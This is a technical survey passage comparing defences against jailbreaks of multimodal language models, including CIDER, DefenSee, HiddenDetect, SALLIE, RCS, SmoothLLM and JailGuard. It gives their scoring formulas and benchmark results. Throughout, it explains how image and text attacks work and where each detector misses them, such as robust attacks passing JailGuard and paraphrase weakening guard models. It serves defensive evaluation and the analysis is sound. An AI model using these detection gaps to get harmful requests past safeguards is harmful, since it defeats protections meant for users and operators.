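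The harmless half of the test may account for much of the gap, since Liang and colleagues paired pictures with questions that suited them, and the similarity of such pairs starts high enough to fall. This pairing may also explain why CIDER did better than chance on JOOD, which Liang and colleagues don't class as a perturbation attack. If the score depends on how well a picture matches its question, it can separate two sets of inputs without detecting any noise. However, Liang and colleagues ran CIDER as a baseline for their own detector, and a set-up mistake could also have lowered CIDER's scores.

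None of these experiments isolates split intent, so that part of the prediction still rests on the logic alone.

### DefenSee: describing the image in words

Wang, Fok and Thing (2025), in *DefenSee*, deal with the attacks that CIDER was not built for. Their system extracts what the image shows and what is written in it, then puts both into a prompt for the target model:

1. A first filter compares the input with small stored sets of malicious and harmless examples. Inputs that look harmless skip the remaining steps.
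2. One tool marks the regions of the image that draw most and least of a vision model's attention. A second cuts out the foreground, and a third reads any lettering.
3. GPT-4o describes the marked regions and the foreground in text.
4. A template combines the lettering, the descriptions and the user's typed request. It tells the target model to act as a security auditor, to refuse if the request could lead to harm, and otherwise to carry it out safely.

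In DefenSee's last step, which Wang and colleagues call a cross-modal consistency check, the target model reads the template and either refuses or answers in a single call, without any consistency score being computed.

This makes DefenSee harder to classify than CIDER. All the image processing takes place before the target model runs, and nothing checks the answer afterwards, so it isn't a post-query defence. But apart from the first filter, it doesn't reach a verdict before the target model starts to write. It is best described as pre-query preparation for the target model's own judgement, much like Self-reminder with a description of the image attached. DefenSee therefore can't be scored for recall or AUROC as a separate detector. DefenSee reports the attack success rate and the share of harmless tasks refused.

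The first filter could be a weak point. For an input x, it computes two scores from CLIP embeddings:

s_mal = highest similarity of x to a stored malicious example

s_ben = 1 − highest similarity of x to a stored harmless example

The thresholds are 0.72 and 0.16. In the main description, the full procedure runs if either score exceeds its threshold, but in the appendix it runs only if both do. Under the appendix's rule, an attack that resembles none of the stored malicious examples would skip every later step.

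### DefenSee's results

Wang and colleagues used MM-SafetyBench for attacks and MM-Vet for harmless tasks. They compared DefenSee with ECSO, a defence that has the target model judge its own answer, and with two versions of AdaShield, which adds a safety prompt without processing the image. AdaShield-S uses a fixed prompt, and AdaShield-A adapts the prompt to the query. The first three columns give attack success rates on MiniGPT-4, and the last gives the range over MiniGPT-4 and a LLaVA model.

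| Defence | Lettering | Generated picture | Both | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefenSee | 1.70% | 1.58% | 0.92% | 12.16–13.76% |
| AdaShield-A | 7.20% | 8.78% | 8.33% | 13.07–28.21% |
| AdaShield-S | 9.82% | 11.37% | 9.82% | 19.04–30.28% |
| ECSO | 41.52% | 45.45% | 42.14% | 3.21–3.90% |
| None | 45.83% | 47.38% | 48.63% | not reported |

The last column gives ranges because two tables in the paper assign the refusal figures to opposite models. Either way, DefenSee refused about one in every seven or eight harmless tasks. It took an average of 6.68 seconds per input, compared with 5.15 seconds without a defence and more than 15 for ECSO.

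DefenSee's attack success rate of 1.70% or less on MiniGPT-4 is very low, but MiniGPT-4 dates from 2023 and is far behind current models. DefenSee relies on the target model to follow a long instruction and judge the request, so this result is weak evidence of how a modern model would respond to the same template. On LLaVA, DefenSee reduced the rate to 0.12% or less, but AdaShield-A had already reduced it to 0.24% or less, which left almost no room for improvement.

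The test also favoured DefenSee because Wang and colleagues chose the two filter thresholds using the same benchmarks as in the final results. They minimised the sum of attack success on samples from MM-SafetyBench and refusals on MM-Vet. Both rates would probably be higher on new data.

It isn't clear how much DefenSee's image processing contributes. On images with both a picture and lettering, attacks succeeded 1.79% of the time with all three image tools, counting any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. With one tool removed, the rate was between 1.90% and 2.26%, a difference of at most about eight answers out of 1,680. Removing the tool that reads lettering raised the rate only to 1.90%, perhaps because GPT-4o reads the words anyway. AdaShield-S prevented most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, using a fixed prompt and no transcription, so much of DefenSee's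 result may come from the wording of its template.

Wang and colleagues leave perturbed images to future work. A description would probably not help against these images, because GPT-4o would describe the visible scene and leave out the noise. The template could still stop the attack if the typed request were openly harmful.

### What transcription adds on its own

In the 2026 experiments that included CIDER, Zhang and colleagues also measured the effect of transcription. They had the target model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, copy out the text in an image and describe anything else in one sentence, then passed the result to guard models. WildGuard, a text-only guard model, blocked 92% of attacks in the six image formats when given the transcript, up from 9% without it.

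The increase in wrongly blocked harmless images depended heavily on the guard model. WildGuard went from blocking none of them to blocking 69%, whereas Llama Guard 3's block rate rose by 70 percentage points on attacks and only 9 on harmless images. The harmless questions came from a set that tends to provoke mistaken refusals, so the increase should be smaller in everyday use.

When the target model rephrased the transcript before it went to WildGuard, the share of attacks blocked fell from 92% to 42%. The raw transcript kept about 80% of the content words in the original request, and the rephrased version kept only 25%. Exact wording therefore matters, which is a good reason for DefenSee to copy text in the image word for word as well as describe the scene.

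Transcription also helps when an attacker splits one request between the typed text and the image. In one experiment, with the opening words in the text and the rest in the image, the attack success rate was 34% without a defence and 28% with WildGuard alone. It fell to 5% when WildGuard received a plain-language restatement of the typed text and the transcript together.

That is easier than true split intent, because joining the pieces restores a request that is harmful as written. When the input is a photograph and an innocent question, the description has to mention the right object, and the guard model has to work out what the combination implies. Zhang and colleagues say their source of harmful requests can't provide such cases, and they leave them untested.

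An attacker can also switch to text alone. Zhang and colleagues counted a request as broken if any of eleven attacks succeeded, five of which used only text. By that measure, 66% of requests were broken with the best guard model alone. With transcription and the restatement added, the lowest rate was 68%, so closing the image channel added no measurable protection against an attacker who could try other attacks.

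### What a check of the raw input can and cannot detect

A check before the model answers can find noise, text and recognisable objects in the image, as well as an openly harmful request. It can also work without access to the target model, as CIDER does.

Without access to the target model, CIDER can't tell whether an attack would work. It flagged 93.87% of the ImgJP pairs, but only 6.5% of those attacks succeeded on an undefended Qwen-VL, so most of its flags for that model stopped attacks that would have failed anyway. Missing an attack that works is a worse error, and CIDER may do this when an image barely changes under denoising but still steers the target model.

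Transcription has a similar gap when one model reads the image and another answers. GPT-4o might overlook a word that the target model picks up, or read one that the target model can't. Zhang and colleagues avoided much of this by having the target model write the transcript. They also let an automated attacker choose between typed text and several image formats. It settled on low-contrast lettering for 68 of 100 requests but did no better overall than an attacker limited to text. The target model couldn't follow requests in lettering too faint for it to transcribe.

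Even a perfect transcript of an image leaves out how the image affects the target model. For example, a perturbed photograph of a garden can be correctly described as a photograph of a garden. The harmful effect arises only when the target model processes the pixels, so a defence can observe it only in the model's internal activity or its answer.

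## HiddenDetect and SALLIE: reading the model's internal activity before it answers

HiddenDetect and SALLIE are pre-query defences. Each runs the input through a multimodal model, stops before the first word of the answer, and computes a score from the model's hidden states. HiddenDetect compares the hidden states with words that models use when they refuse, and SALLIE compares them with stored examples of attacks and harmless inputs.

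### Why a model can detect harm and still comply

A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers, often about 30. Each layer updates every token's hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers, by adding two terms:

h(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + attention(t, l) + MLP(t, l)

Here t is the token's position and l is the layer. The attention term brings in information only from the tokens up to and including t, and the MLP term comes from a small network that works on each position separately. Prompts usually put the image before the question, so the image tokens receive nothing from the question. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) confirmed this on two models in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*. When they swapped the question, the hidden states of the image tokens did not change at all. The last token of the prompt can receive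 information from both the image and the complete question, so HiddenDetect and SALLIE read the hidden states there.

A model chooses the first word of its answer by multiplying the last token's hidden state in the final layer by a matrix that gives every word in its vocabulary a score. Applying the same matrix to hidden states from earlier layers shows which words would score highest there. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used this method to track words such as "sorry" and "illegal". These words scored higher on unsafe inputs than on safe ones, and the gap was widest in the middle layers and narrower near the end. A model's middle layers can therefore contain a signal of harm that is too weak by the final layer to produce a refusal.

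The signal was weaker and peaked later in jailbreaks than in direct requests, and it peaked latest when the jailbreak included a generated picture. Later peaks were correlated with higher attack success rates. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the signal is delayed because the model first has to identify the request in the picture and text. They also strengthened the weights of 14 layers in LLaVA-1.6 by 20%, and refusals of harmless questions with alarming words rose from 33 to 49. This shows that those layers affect refusals, but it doesn't establish that the delay causes the model to comply.

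Zhang and colleagues ran a cleaner test of split intent. They paired a safe scene and a hazardous scene with each of two requests, one to describe the scene and one to act in it. Only acting in the hazardous scene was unsafe, so a rule that used just the image or just the text could rank that case first in at most half of the groups. A simple classifier trained on SmolVLM2's hidden states ranked the unsafe case first in 93.0% of groups at layer 7, but in only 55.6% at the last layer. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 95.8% at layer 11 and 83.1% at the last layer. The hidden states therefore contain the information needed to recognise split intent, but it is harder to extract just before the model answers. A classifier that received the image and text states from separate runs did almost as well as the best of these classifiers, so the result doesn't prove that the model combines the two.

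### How HiddenDetect scores an input

HiddenDetect trains no classifier. Its first three steps prepare it for a particular model, and the last two run on every input:

1. Collect refusal words from the model's answers to harmful image-and-text pairs. Then look at the five highest-scoring words in each layer, add any that relate to refusal, and repeat until few new ones appear.
2. Build a refusal vector r with one entry for every word in the vocabulary: 1 if the word is on the list and 0 if it isn't.
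3. Choose the layers, using six safe and six unsafe prompts. For each layer, subtract the average safe score from the average unsafe score. The range runs from the first layer to the last whose difference is larger than the final layer's.
4. Take the last token's hidden state h_l at each chosen layer and compute its similarity to the refusal vector, where W is the vocabulary matrix:

F_l = cos(h_l W, r)

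5. Add up the area under the curve of F_l across the chosen layers, and flag the input if the area exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a harmless question scores 0.00, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 across five layers, and an attack scores 0.00, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.02. Averaging each neighbouring pair of scores and adding the averages gives an area of 0.035 for the question and 0.070 for the attack, so a threshold of 0.05 separates them.

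The published list has 20 entries. Some, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", are typical of refusals, but others, such as "criminal", "deadly" and "conspiracy", are associated with dangerous subjects. HiddenDetect may therefore respond to the topic of a question as well as to the model's tendency to refuse it.

### HiddenDetect's results and later tests

Jiang and colleagues used two text tests and two image tests. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that can sound dangerous, and FigTxt combines plain-text requests from FigStep with 300 harmless queries. The image attacks came from MM-SafetyBench and FigStep (FigImg), and MM-Vet supplied the harmless examples for both tests. The table gives AUROC, and its last column shows the average for GradSafe, a gradient-based detector.

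| Model | XSTest | FigTxt | MM-SafetyBench | FigImg | Average | GradSafe average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.868 | 0.976 | 0.997 | 0.846 | 0.922 | 0.798 |
| CogVLM | 0.834 | 0.962 | 0.991 | 0.823 | 0.903 | 0.776 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.762 | 0.866 | 0.910 | 0.764 | 0.826 | 0.721 |

The other baselines included perplexity, GPT-4V as a judge, JailGuard and CIDER. On LLaVA, JailGuard averaged 0.755 and CIDER 0.750. The choice of layers mattered most on FigImg, where a simplified version of the score reached 0.830 with the chosen layers and 0.640 with all layers.

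The image tests were fairly easy because all the attacks used rendered text or generated pictures, while the harmless inputs came from a single set of ordinary image questions. Three of the six unsafe prompts used to choose the layers also follow the formats of MM-SafetyBench and FigStep, so those attacks weren't entirely new to the detector. XSTest better tests whether HiddenDetect just reacts to dangerous subjects, and HiddenDetect scored about 0.1 lower on it than on FigTxt on every model.

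Later tests of HiddenDetect gave weaker results. Hua, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, report an AUROC of 0.83 on MM-SafetyBench and 0.58 on FigStep for a LLaVA model, even though the harmless questions came from a newer version of MM-Vet. On a broader mix of attacks and harmless inputs, HiddenDetect caught 79.9% of attacks on LLaVA-1.6 and flagged 16.8% of harmless inputs. On the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it caught 85.4% of attacks but flagged 37.3% of harmless inputs.

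The signal also varies with how an attack presents its request. *Reading Scene States* (2026) applied HiddenDetect's measure to three models and found a weaker late-layer signal for its scene-based harmful inputs than for MM-SafetyBench-style images. The difference was statistically significant in Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B but not in LLaVA-1.5-13B. A threshold set on the older MM-SafetyBench-style attacks could therefore be too high to catch the newer scene-based ones.

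### How SALLIE compares an input with stored examples

Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, detect both jailbreaks and prompt injections, or planted instructions. They store hidden states from about 45,000 harmless inputs and 20,000 attacks, covering text and images. For a new input, SALLIE runs the model once without generating any text:

1. Take the last token's hidden state at each layer in a chosen range, and optionally compress it to fewer numbers.
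2. At each layer, find the k stored examples most similar to it, and compute the share that are attacks.
3. Average these shares across the layers and flag the input if the average reaches a threshold τ.

For example, if k is 5 and the nearest examples at three layers include 5, 4 and 3 attacks, the shares are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. The average is 0.8, so a threshold of 0.65 would flag the input.

The test set had 1,559 attacks and 1,060 harmless inputs. The next table shows the results with SALLIE's settings tuned separately for each model. "Missed" is the false negative rate, the share of attacks that SALLIE let through. The image columns combine jailbreaks with prompt injections.

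| Model | Text: false positives | Text: missed | Images: false positives | Images: missed | Time, text | Time, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | 6.0% | 23.2% | 0.0% | 29.3% | 0.22 s | 1.20 s |
| Phi-3.5-vision-instruct | 0.5% | 34.3% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 0.71 s | 2.04 s |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B-Instruct | 0.2% | 60.1% | 0.0% | 71.8% | 0.26 s | 0.54 s |

The times are for 1,000 tokens and leave out the image encoder. They include running the language model over the prompt, which is needed to answer anyway, so the extra delay could be smaller if the defence could reuse the target model's own hidden states. For images, searching the stored examples takes most of the time. For Gemma-3, compressing each hidden state to 64 numbers cut this search from about a second to under 50 milliseconds with almost the same accuracy. JailGuard took about 12.9 seconds per input in the same study,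 though on a different computing setup.

All 200 image jailbreaks were FigStep images. SALLIE detected every one on Phi-3.5, but missed 24% on Gemma-3 and all of them on SmolVLM2. SmolVLM2 had less safety training than Phi-3.5, so its hidden states may separate harmful requests from harmless ones less clearly, but the models differ in too many other ways to establish the cause.

Even the perfect score on Phi-3.5 is hard to interpret. SALLIE's stored attacks include 6,000 image jailbreaks from JailBreakV-28K, which contains FigStep images, so they may have included examples of the same format. The harmless test images also came from ordinary visual question sets, so SALLIE could have separated them from the attacks by detecting lettering, the same shortcut as in JailGuard's test set.

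A general-purpose judge, GPT-4.1-mini with a short description of the task, made fewer errors than the tuned SALLIE on Phi-3.5. It missed 13% of all attacks and flagged at most 0.2% of harmless inputs, while SALLIE missed 20% and flagged 4.9%. The judge did worse on FigStep, where it missed a third of the images. It also has to generate text, usually through a paid remote service.

Azov and colleagues also tested HiddenDetect, which missed all 200 FigStep images at a strict threshold. This is compatible with an AUROC of 0.846, because a detector can rank inputs fairly well overall while catching almost nothing at a very low false positive rate. However, the result is uncertain because they describe HiddenDetect in their appendix as measuring distance from harmless examples, which isn't how the published method works.

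### How much SALLIE depends on calibration

SALLIE has four settings: the number of neighbours k, the amount of compression, the range of layers and the threshold. Azov and colleagues compared three ways of choosing them. In the shared version, every model uses the same settings, with one set for text and another for images. The threshold-only version keeps these settings but adjusts the threshold for each model. The fully calibrated version tunes all four for each model. In every case, they sought the settings that missed the fewest attacks while keeping the false positive rate at or below 0.1% on a validation set separate from the test data.

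The table gives F1 scores, which account for both missed attacks and false alarms. F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of attacks flagged, FP is the number of harmless inputs flagged and FN is the number of attacks missed. A perfect detector scores 1. The shared settings were chosen without using Gemma-4-E2B-it.

| Model | Input | Shared | Threshold-only | Fully calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
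| Gemma-3 | text | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-3 | images | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Phi-3.5 | text | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Phi-3.5 | images | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| SmolVLM2 | text | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| SmolVLM2 | images | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Gemma-4 | text | 0.62 | 0.79 | not tested |
| Gemma-4 | images | 0.68 | 0.98 | not tested |

On Phi-3.5 with images, lowering the threshold alone from 0.90 to 0.68 raised recall from about a third to 97.5% with no false alarms. For SmolVLM2 on text, no threshold kept false alarms within the limit on the validation set, so the 0.32 comes from the closest available value.

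Full calibration made Phi-3.5 slightly worse on images because it led SALLIE to flag too many harmless inputs. It selected a threshold of 0.06 with 11 neighbours at each of eight layers, so about six attacks among the 88 neighbours were enough to flag an input. With these settings, SALLIE flagged at most 0.1% of the harmless validation images, but all 1,000 of those came from a single dataset. On the test images, it flagged 5% of harmless questions from MM-Vet and 37% of those from LLaVA-Bench.

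These detectors can also miss new attacks. On Gemma-3, the fully calibrated SALLIE caught 99% of one set of image-based prompt injections but missed all 140 in another set, Astra. On Phi-3.5, it caught every attack in both sets, so good results on one model are a poor guide to which attacks it will miss on another.

### When unfamiliar inputs look harmful

Some detectors learn only from harmless inputs and flag anything that looks different, which should help them catch new attacks. JailDAM works this way, though it uses CLIP embeddings rather than the target model's hidden states. When Hua and colleagues added harmless questions from unfamiliar fields, such as medical imaging, to its test, JailDAM mistook many of them for attacks. Recall stayed at about 95%, but precision dropped from 95% to 57%. The larger share of harmless inputs could explain part of that drop, but AUROC, which doesn't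 depend on that share, also fell from 0.91 to 0.71.

Their own method, RCS, learns from examples of both kinds. One version converts the hidden state into a shorter list of numbers, z, and compares two distances:

s = distance from z to the k-th nearest harmless example − distance from z to the k-th nearest attack

An unfamiliar medical question may be far from the harmless examples, but it should also be far from the attacks, so the two distances largely cancel out. On LLaVA-1.6, this version caught 94.1% of attacks, including attacks of a type absent from its training data, with an average false positive rate of 10.1%. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the false positive rate was around 18% or higher, which blocks too many harmless questions for most uses.

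SALLIE also stores both kinds of example, but its score depends on which ones are nearest to the input, regardless of their distance. A completely unfamiliar input still gets k neighbours, so the score cannot show that none of the stored examples is a good match.

RCS has trouble with new attacks too. It failed to detect attacks spread over several turns of conversation until Hua and colleagues added examples of them, though 5 to 10 examples were enough for a large improvement. This helps an operator who already has examples of an attack, but the first users to try a new one would get through.

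*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used text-only models to examine what such detectors learn. The researchers trained classifiers on the last token's hidden state to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions. The classifiers were over 98% accurate on new examples from the same datasets, but recognised only 0% to 43% of harmful requests from two other datasets. Using models with 70 or 72 billion parameters did not improve the results, so SALLIE's errors are probably not due only to the small size of the models it was tested on.

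They then replaced the harmful part of each request with something innocent but kept the sentence structure, so a question about making a weapon might become one about making bread. The classifiers labelled between 63% and 92% of these harmless versions as malicious. When Wang and colleagues rephrased the same innocent content, most of the errors disappeared. The classifiers also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe questions in XSTest, such as "How to kill a Python process". The classifiers had learned the typical wording of harmful requests and a set of alarming words, which a much simpler word-counting classifier could also learn. HiddenDetect doesn't train a classifier in this way, but the XSTest result is relevant to it because it uses a list of dangerous words.

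Adjusting the threshold can't always fix these errors. Zhang and colleagues used one safety benchmark to train classifiers on the hidden states of two multimodal models, then tested them on another benchmark. In one direction, the classifiers flagged between 55.0% and 79.5% of harmless inputs. Resetting the threshold using harmless examples from the second benchmark cut this to about 5%, but average recall was then only 6% to 14%. AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.67, so the classifiers could barely rank harmful inputs above harmless ones, and changing the threshold doesn't improve the ranking. Phi-3.5 did so well after a change of threshold because it already ranked the test images well.

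*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) describes a detector for unfamiliar prompts that runs alongside an existing safety check. It compares the hidden states of incoming prompts with those from each known source of attacks and raises an alarm when they match none of them. An alarm can indicate to an operator that the safety check may need new examples, but it does not establish that the user means harm.

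### Who can use these detectors

Both methods need access to the model's internals, which customers of a remote service don't have. Some deployed systems combine internal probes with classifiers that check the answer. Azov and colleagues suggest that customers could put an open model in front of a closed one and read the open model's hidden states, but they haven't tested this. This setup would also lose the main advantage of looking inside the target model, because an image that steers one model may have little effect on another.

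An attacker who has an open model's weights can compute the detector's score while designing the attack. Neither the HiddenDetect paper nor the SALLIE paper reports a test against such an adaptive attack. Their image tests also leave out perturbed images, the attacks for which internal activity should be most useful. The mixed test by Hua and colleagues includes perturbed images, but its main results combine them with other attacks.

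## JailGuard: comparing the answers to altered copies of a query

JailGuard, developed by Zhang and colleagues, does not need access to the target model's hidden states. It compares the model's answers to altered copies of a query, because its developers expect attacks to be more fragile than harmless queries. Attackers often adjust the wording or the pixels until the model complies, so a small change can be enough to make it refuse again. A harmless question about a holiday photo should get much the same answer if the photo is slightly blurred.

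### SmoothLLM and the fragility premise

The idea was first tried on text. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) studied attacks that append a string of computed characters, called a suffix, to a harmful request. The best-known method, GCG, needs about 256,000 queries to find one suffix. Its suffixes had an attack success rate of 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, both open text models. Changing 10% of the characters in each suffix could bring the rate below 1%.

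A defender doesn't know where a suffix begins, or whether there is one, so SmoothLLM alters the whole prompt:

1. Make N copies of the prompt. In each copy, change a fixed percentage of the characters by inserting new ones, replacing scattered ones or overwriting a block.
2. Send the copies to the model and decide whether each answer is a jailbreak or a refusal.
3. Take a majority vote and return one of the answers from the winning side.

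Suppose the changes break the attack in each copy with probability α, independently of the other copies. The vote then stops the attack with probability

P = Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N−t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

In this formula, t is the number of copies in which the attack fails, and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With five copies, P is about 94% when α = 0.8 and about 6% when α = 0.2. Extra copies therefore make the vote more reliable against attacks that usually fail on an altered copy, but less reliable against attacks that usually still work. To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that a suffix stops working once at least k of its characters have changed, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

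With more than six copies and scattered replacements, GCG's success rate fell below 1% on both models. Character changes were less effective against attacks in fluent prose. PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites a request until the target model complies, kept about half its success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, though its rate on GPT-3.5 fell by a factor of 29. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) also describes character changes as only moderately effective against such attacks, and says they reduce ordinary performance too much. In one of SmoothLLM's own tests, with 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on everyday physical reasoning questions fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

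### How JailGuard scores a query

JailGuard extends the method to images and replaces the vote with a comparison of what the answers say:

1. Make N = 8 altered copies of the query, P_1 to P_8.
2. Send each copy to the target model M and collect the answers, R_i = M(P_i).
3. Convert each answer into a vector V_i by averaging the vectors of its words.
4. Compute the cosine similarity S_ij of every pair of answer vectors, V_i and V_j.

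5. Divide each row of this matrix by its sum, so that the row adds up to 1 and can be treated as a probability distribution:

Q_i(x) = S_ix / Σ_y S_iy

6. Compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between every pair of rows. It is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

D_ij = Σ_x Q_i(x) ln(Q_i(x) / Q_j(x))

7. Flag the query if any D_ij reaches the threshold, which is 0.025 for images and 0.02 for text. Also flag it if all the answers are refusals.

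The refusal rule covers attacks that fail in every altered copy of the query. The eight answers are then all refusals, which resemble one another, so their divergence is low. Without the rule, JailGuard would let the query through.

A small example uses three answers instead of eight. Answers 1 and 2 comply with the request and have a similarity of 0.95. Answer 3 is a refusal, with a similarity of 0.60 to each of the others.

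| Answer | Similarity to answers 1, 2 and 3 | Row divided by its sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (complies) | 1, 0.95, 0.60 | 0.392, 0.373, 0.235 |
| 2 (complies) | 0.95, 1, 0.60 | 0.373, 0.392, 0.235 |
| 3 (refuses) | 0.60, 0.60, 1 | 0.273, 0.273, 0.455 |

The divergence from row 1 to row 3 is

0.392 ln(0.392/0.273) + 0.373 ln(0.373/0.273) + 0.235 ln(0.235/0.455) ≈ 0.10

KL divergence depends on direction, and from row 3 to row 1 it is about 0.12. Both values are well above 0.025, so JailGuard flags the query. The divergence between rows 1 and 2 is only about 0.001. If all three answers had been similar, at 0.95, 0.93 and 0.94, the largest divergence would have been about 0.002 and JailGuard would have let the query through.

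One refusal among eight answers can still be enough to flag a query, which is the main difference from a majority vote. If the other seven answers have a similarity of 0.95 to one another and 0.60 to the refusal, the largest divergence is about 0.06. If an attack has a 20% chance of failing on each copy, the chance of at least one refusal among the eight answers is 83%, but the chance that more than half are refusals is about 1%.

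Zhang and colleagues tested this change on text. When they kept JailGuard's altered copies but used SmoothLLM's vote and a search for refusal phrases, recall fell from 86.1% to 41.8%. Half of their text attacks were hijacking attacks, which needn't lead to a refusal, so the gain for jailbreaks alone is probably smaller.

How JailGuard turns answers into vectors seems to matter much less. It averages word vectors, which ignores word order, but replacing them with vectors from BERT, a larger language model, changed average accuracy on 1,000 text items by less than two percentage points.

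### The ten image alterations

JailGuard has ten ways to alter an image, in three groups:

| Group | Alterations | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | Horizontal flip, vertical flip, rotation by up to 180 degrees, crop and resize | Changes the position, direction or size of the content |
| Region | Small black mask at a random position | Hides part of the image |
| Photometric | Solarisation, greyscale, Gaussian blur, colour jitter, posterisation | Changes pixel values across the image |

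Solarisation inverts every pixel value above a random level, and posterisation reduces the number of colour levels. Colour jitter varies brightness and hue.

The default mix uses three of the ten alterations. Each of the eight copies gets one at random: rotation with probability 0.34, blur with probability 0.45 or posterisation with probability 0.21. Blur and posterisation should remove fine pixel noise, while rotation makes lettering harder to read. All three change only the picture, not the typed question.

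Zhang and colleagues used an optimisation tool to find these probabilities, but mixing alterations causes its own errors. A harmless photograph might get consistent answers when every copy is blurred or when every copy is rotated, but the answers for blurred copies might differ from those for rotated copies. Most of the mix's errors were on inputs that at least one of its alterations would have classified correctly by itself. Choosing the right alteration for each image would have raised accuracy from 82.9% to 98.2%, but a defender cannot know the right choice in advance.

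### Why it counts as pre-query, and what it costs

Zhang and colleagues call JailGuard pre-query because it compares the model's answers to eight altered copies of the query, and the user sees none of those answers. If the query passes, the model answers the original and JailGuard doesn't check that answer. An attack can therefore still get a harmful answer if the answers to the eight copies are consistent.

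A blocked query requires eight model calls, and a query that passes requires nine. Most users ask harmless questions, so an operator would run the model about nine times as often as without the defence. The basic form of SmoothLLM avoids the final call by returning one of the answers already generated, but that answer responds to a damaged copy of the prompt.

JailGuard's delay depends on whether the calls to the model run one after another or together. The CIDER team found that JailGuard took about 8.3 times the model's normal time, roughly what eight calls in a row should take. Zhang and colleagues estimate that checking a text query takes one to two seconds if the operator sends all eight copies as one batch. The check also uses 3,600 to 4,000 tokens, which cost about one cent at GPT-3.5 prices.

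Running the copies together saves time but needs more memory. On MiniGPT-4, each image with its question took 0.49 GB on top of the 15.68 GB for the model. Eight copies of one query took 3.95 GB, an increase of about 25%. Checking four users' queries at once would need about as much extra memory as the model.

An operator can save money by making fewer copies, but JailGuard then catches fewer attacks. In a test on 200 image inputs, the default mix caught 60% of attacks with two copies and 100% with 32. More copies also raise more false alarms, because one unusual answer is enough to flag a query. If each altered copy of a harmless question has a 2% chance of getting an unusual answer, the chance of a false alarm is about 15% with eight copies and 48% with 32. For most alterations, accuracy was highest with six to 14 copies. Zhang and colleagues recommend eight, or four to six when resources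 are limited.

The JailGuard paper also suggests having a smaller model answer the altered copies. This would take less compute, but the smaller model may respond to attacks differently from the target model and may give erratic answers to harmless questions.

### When attacks are not fragile

JailGuard works best against pixel noise, because blurring can disrupt it. A plainly worded request whose intent is split between the text and the image is much harder to detect. In the earlier paper aeroplane example, a blurred or rotated photograph still shows a paper aeroplane, and the model should still give folding instructions. If the photograph showed something dangerous and the model failed to recognise the danger, all eight copies could get similar harmful answers. The divergence would then be low, so JailGuard would let the query through.

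The JailGuard paper reports this kind of failure in text. Some of the attacks JailGuard missed were close to the boundary of what the target model treats as harmful. One asked for help with a story in which a character carries valuables across a border without arousing suspicion. The model treated both the original and its altered copies as ordinary writing requests. JailGuard can detect a jailbreak through refusals only if the target model refuses at least some of the copies.

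JailGuard can also miss an attack because it is too fragile. Suppose a perturbed image of a garden comes with an innocent typed question, and all eight alterations remove the effect of the noise. The model would describe a garden eight times, with no refusals and little divergence, so JailGuard would pass it the original image with the noise intact. This is less likely when the typed request is openly harmful, because the model should then refuse all eight copies and trigger the refusal rule.

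The answers to harmless queries can also vary. A request for group chat names can get completely different answers each time, even when the query is unaltered. Two correct answers about the location of Antarctica were worded so differently that their divergence was 0.11, more than five times the text threshold. Rotating an image can even change the correct answer, for example when the question is about what is at the top of the picture. In the 2025 image test, JailGuard flagged about 124 of the 600 harmless inputs, or roughly one in five.

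### An outside test on six models

Weng and colleagues tested JailGuard on six open multimodal models in their MMJ-Bench comparison. They used only random rotation, because it had done best in the 2023 JailGuard paper. The next table shows how often attacks succeeded without a defence and how often JailGuard flagged them. Each figure is an average over eight sets of attacks, weighted equally.

| Model | Attack success rate, no defence | Attacks flagged |
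|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 50% | 36% |
| MiniGPT-4, 13B | 43% | 51% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 31% | 63% |
| InstructBLIP | 30% | 49% |
| MiniGPT-4, 7B | 29% | 66% |
| Qwen-VL | 17% | 79% |

JailGuard generally flagged more attacks on models that already resisted them well. Weng and colleagues suggest that the method relies on the model's own safety training, which makes sense because a model that complies with almost every altered copy produces few refusals to detect.

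Averaged over the six models, JailGuard flagged between 54% and 62% of each set of perturbed images, 62% of FigStep's rendered-text images and 51% of those made with the MM-SafetyBench method. These results don't show that perturbed images are much more fragile than rendered text. However, rotation may make rendered text easier to detect, and a test with blur could have produced a different ranking.

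These detection rates also make the defence look more useful than it was. On LLaVA-1.5, JailGuard flagged 40% of the attacks in one set of perturbed images, but the attack success rate fell only from 51% to 48%, so most of the flagged attacks would have failed anyway. A likely reason is that JailGuard flags unreliable attacks because their altered copies get mixed answers, while a reliable attack gets harmful answers to every copy. If so, JailGuard is most likely to miss the most effective attacks.

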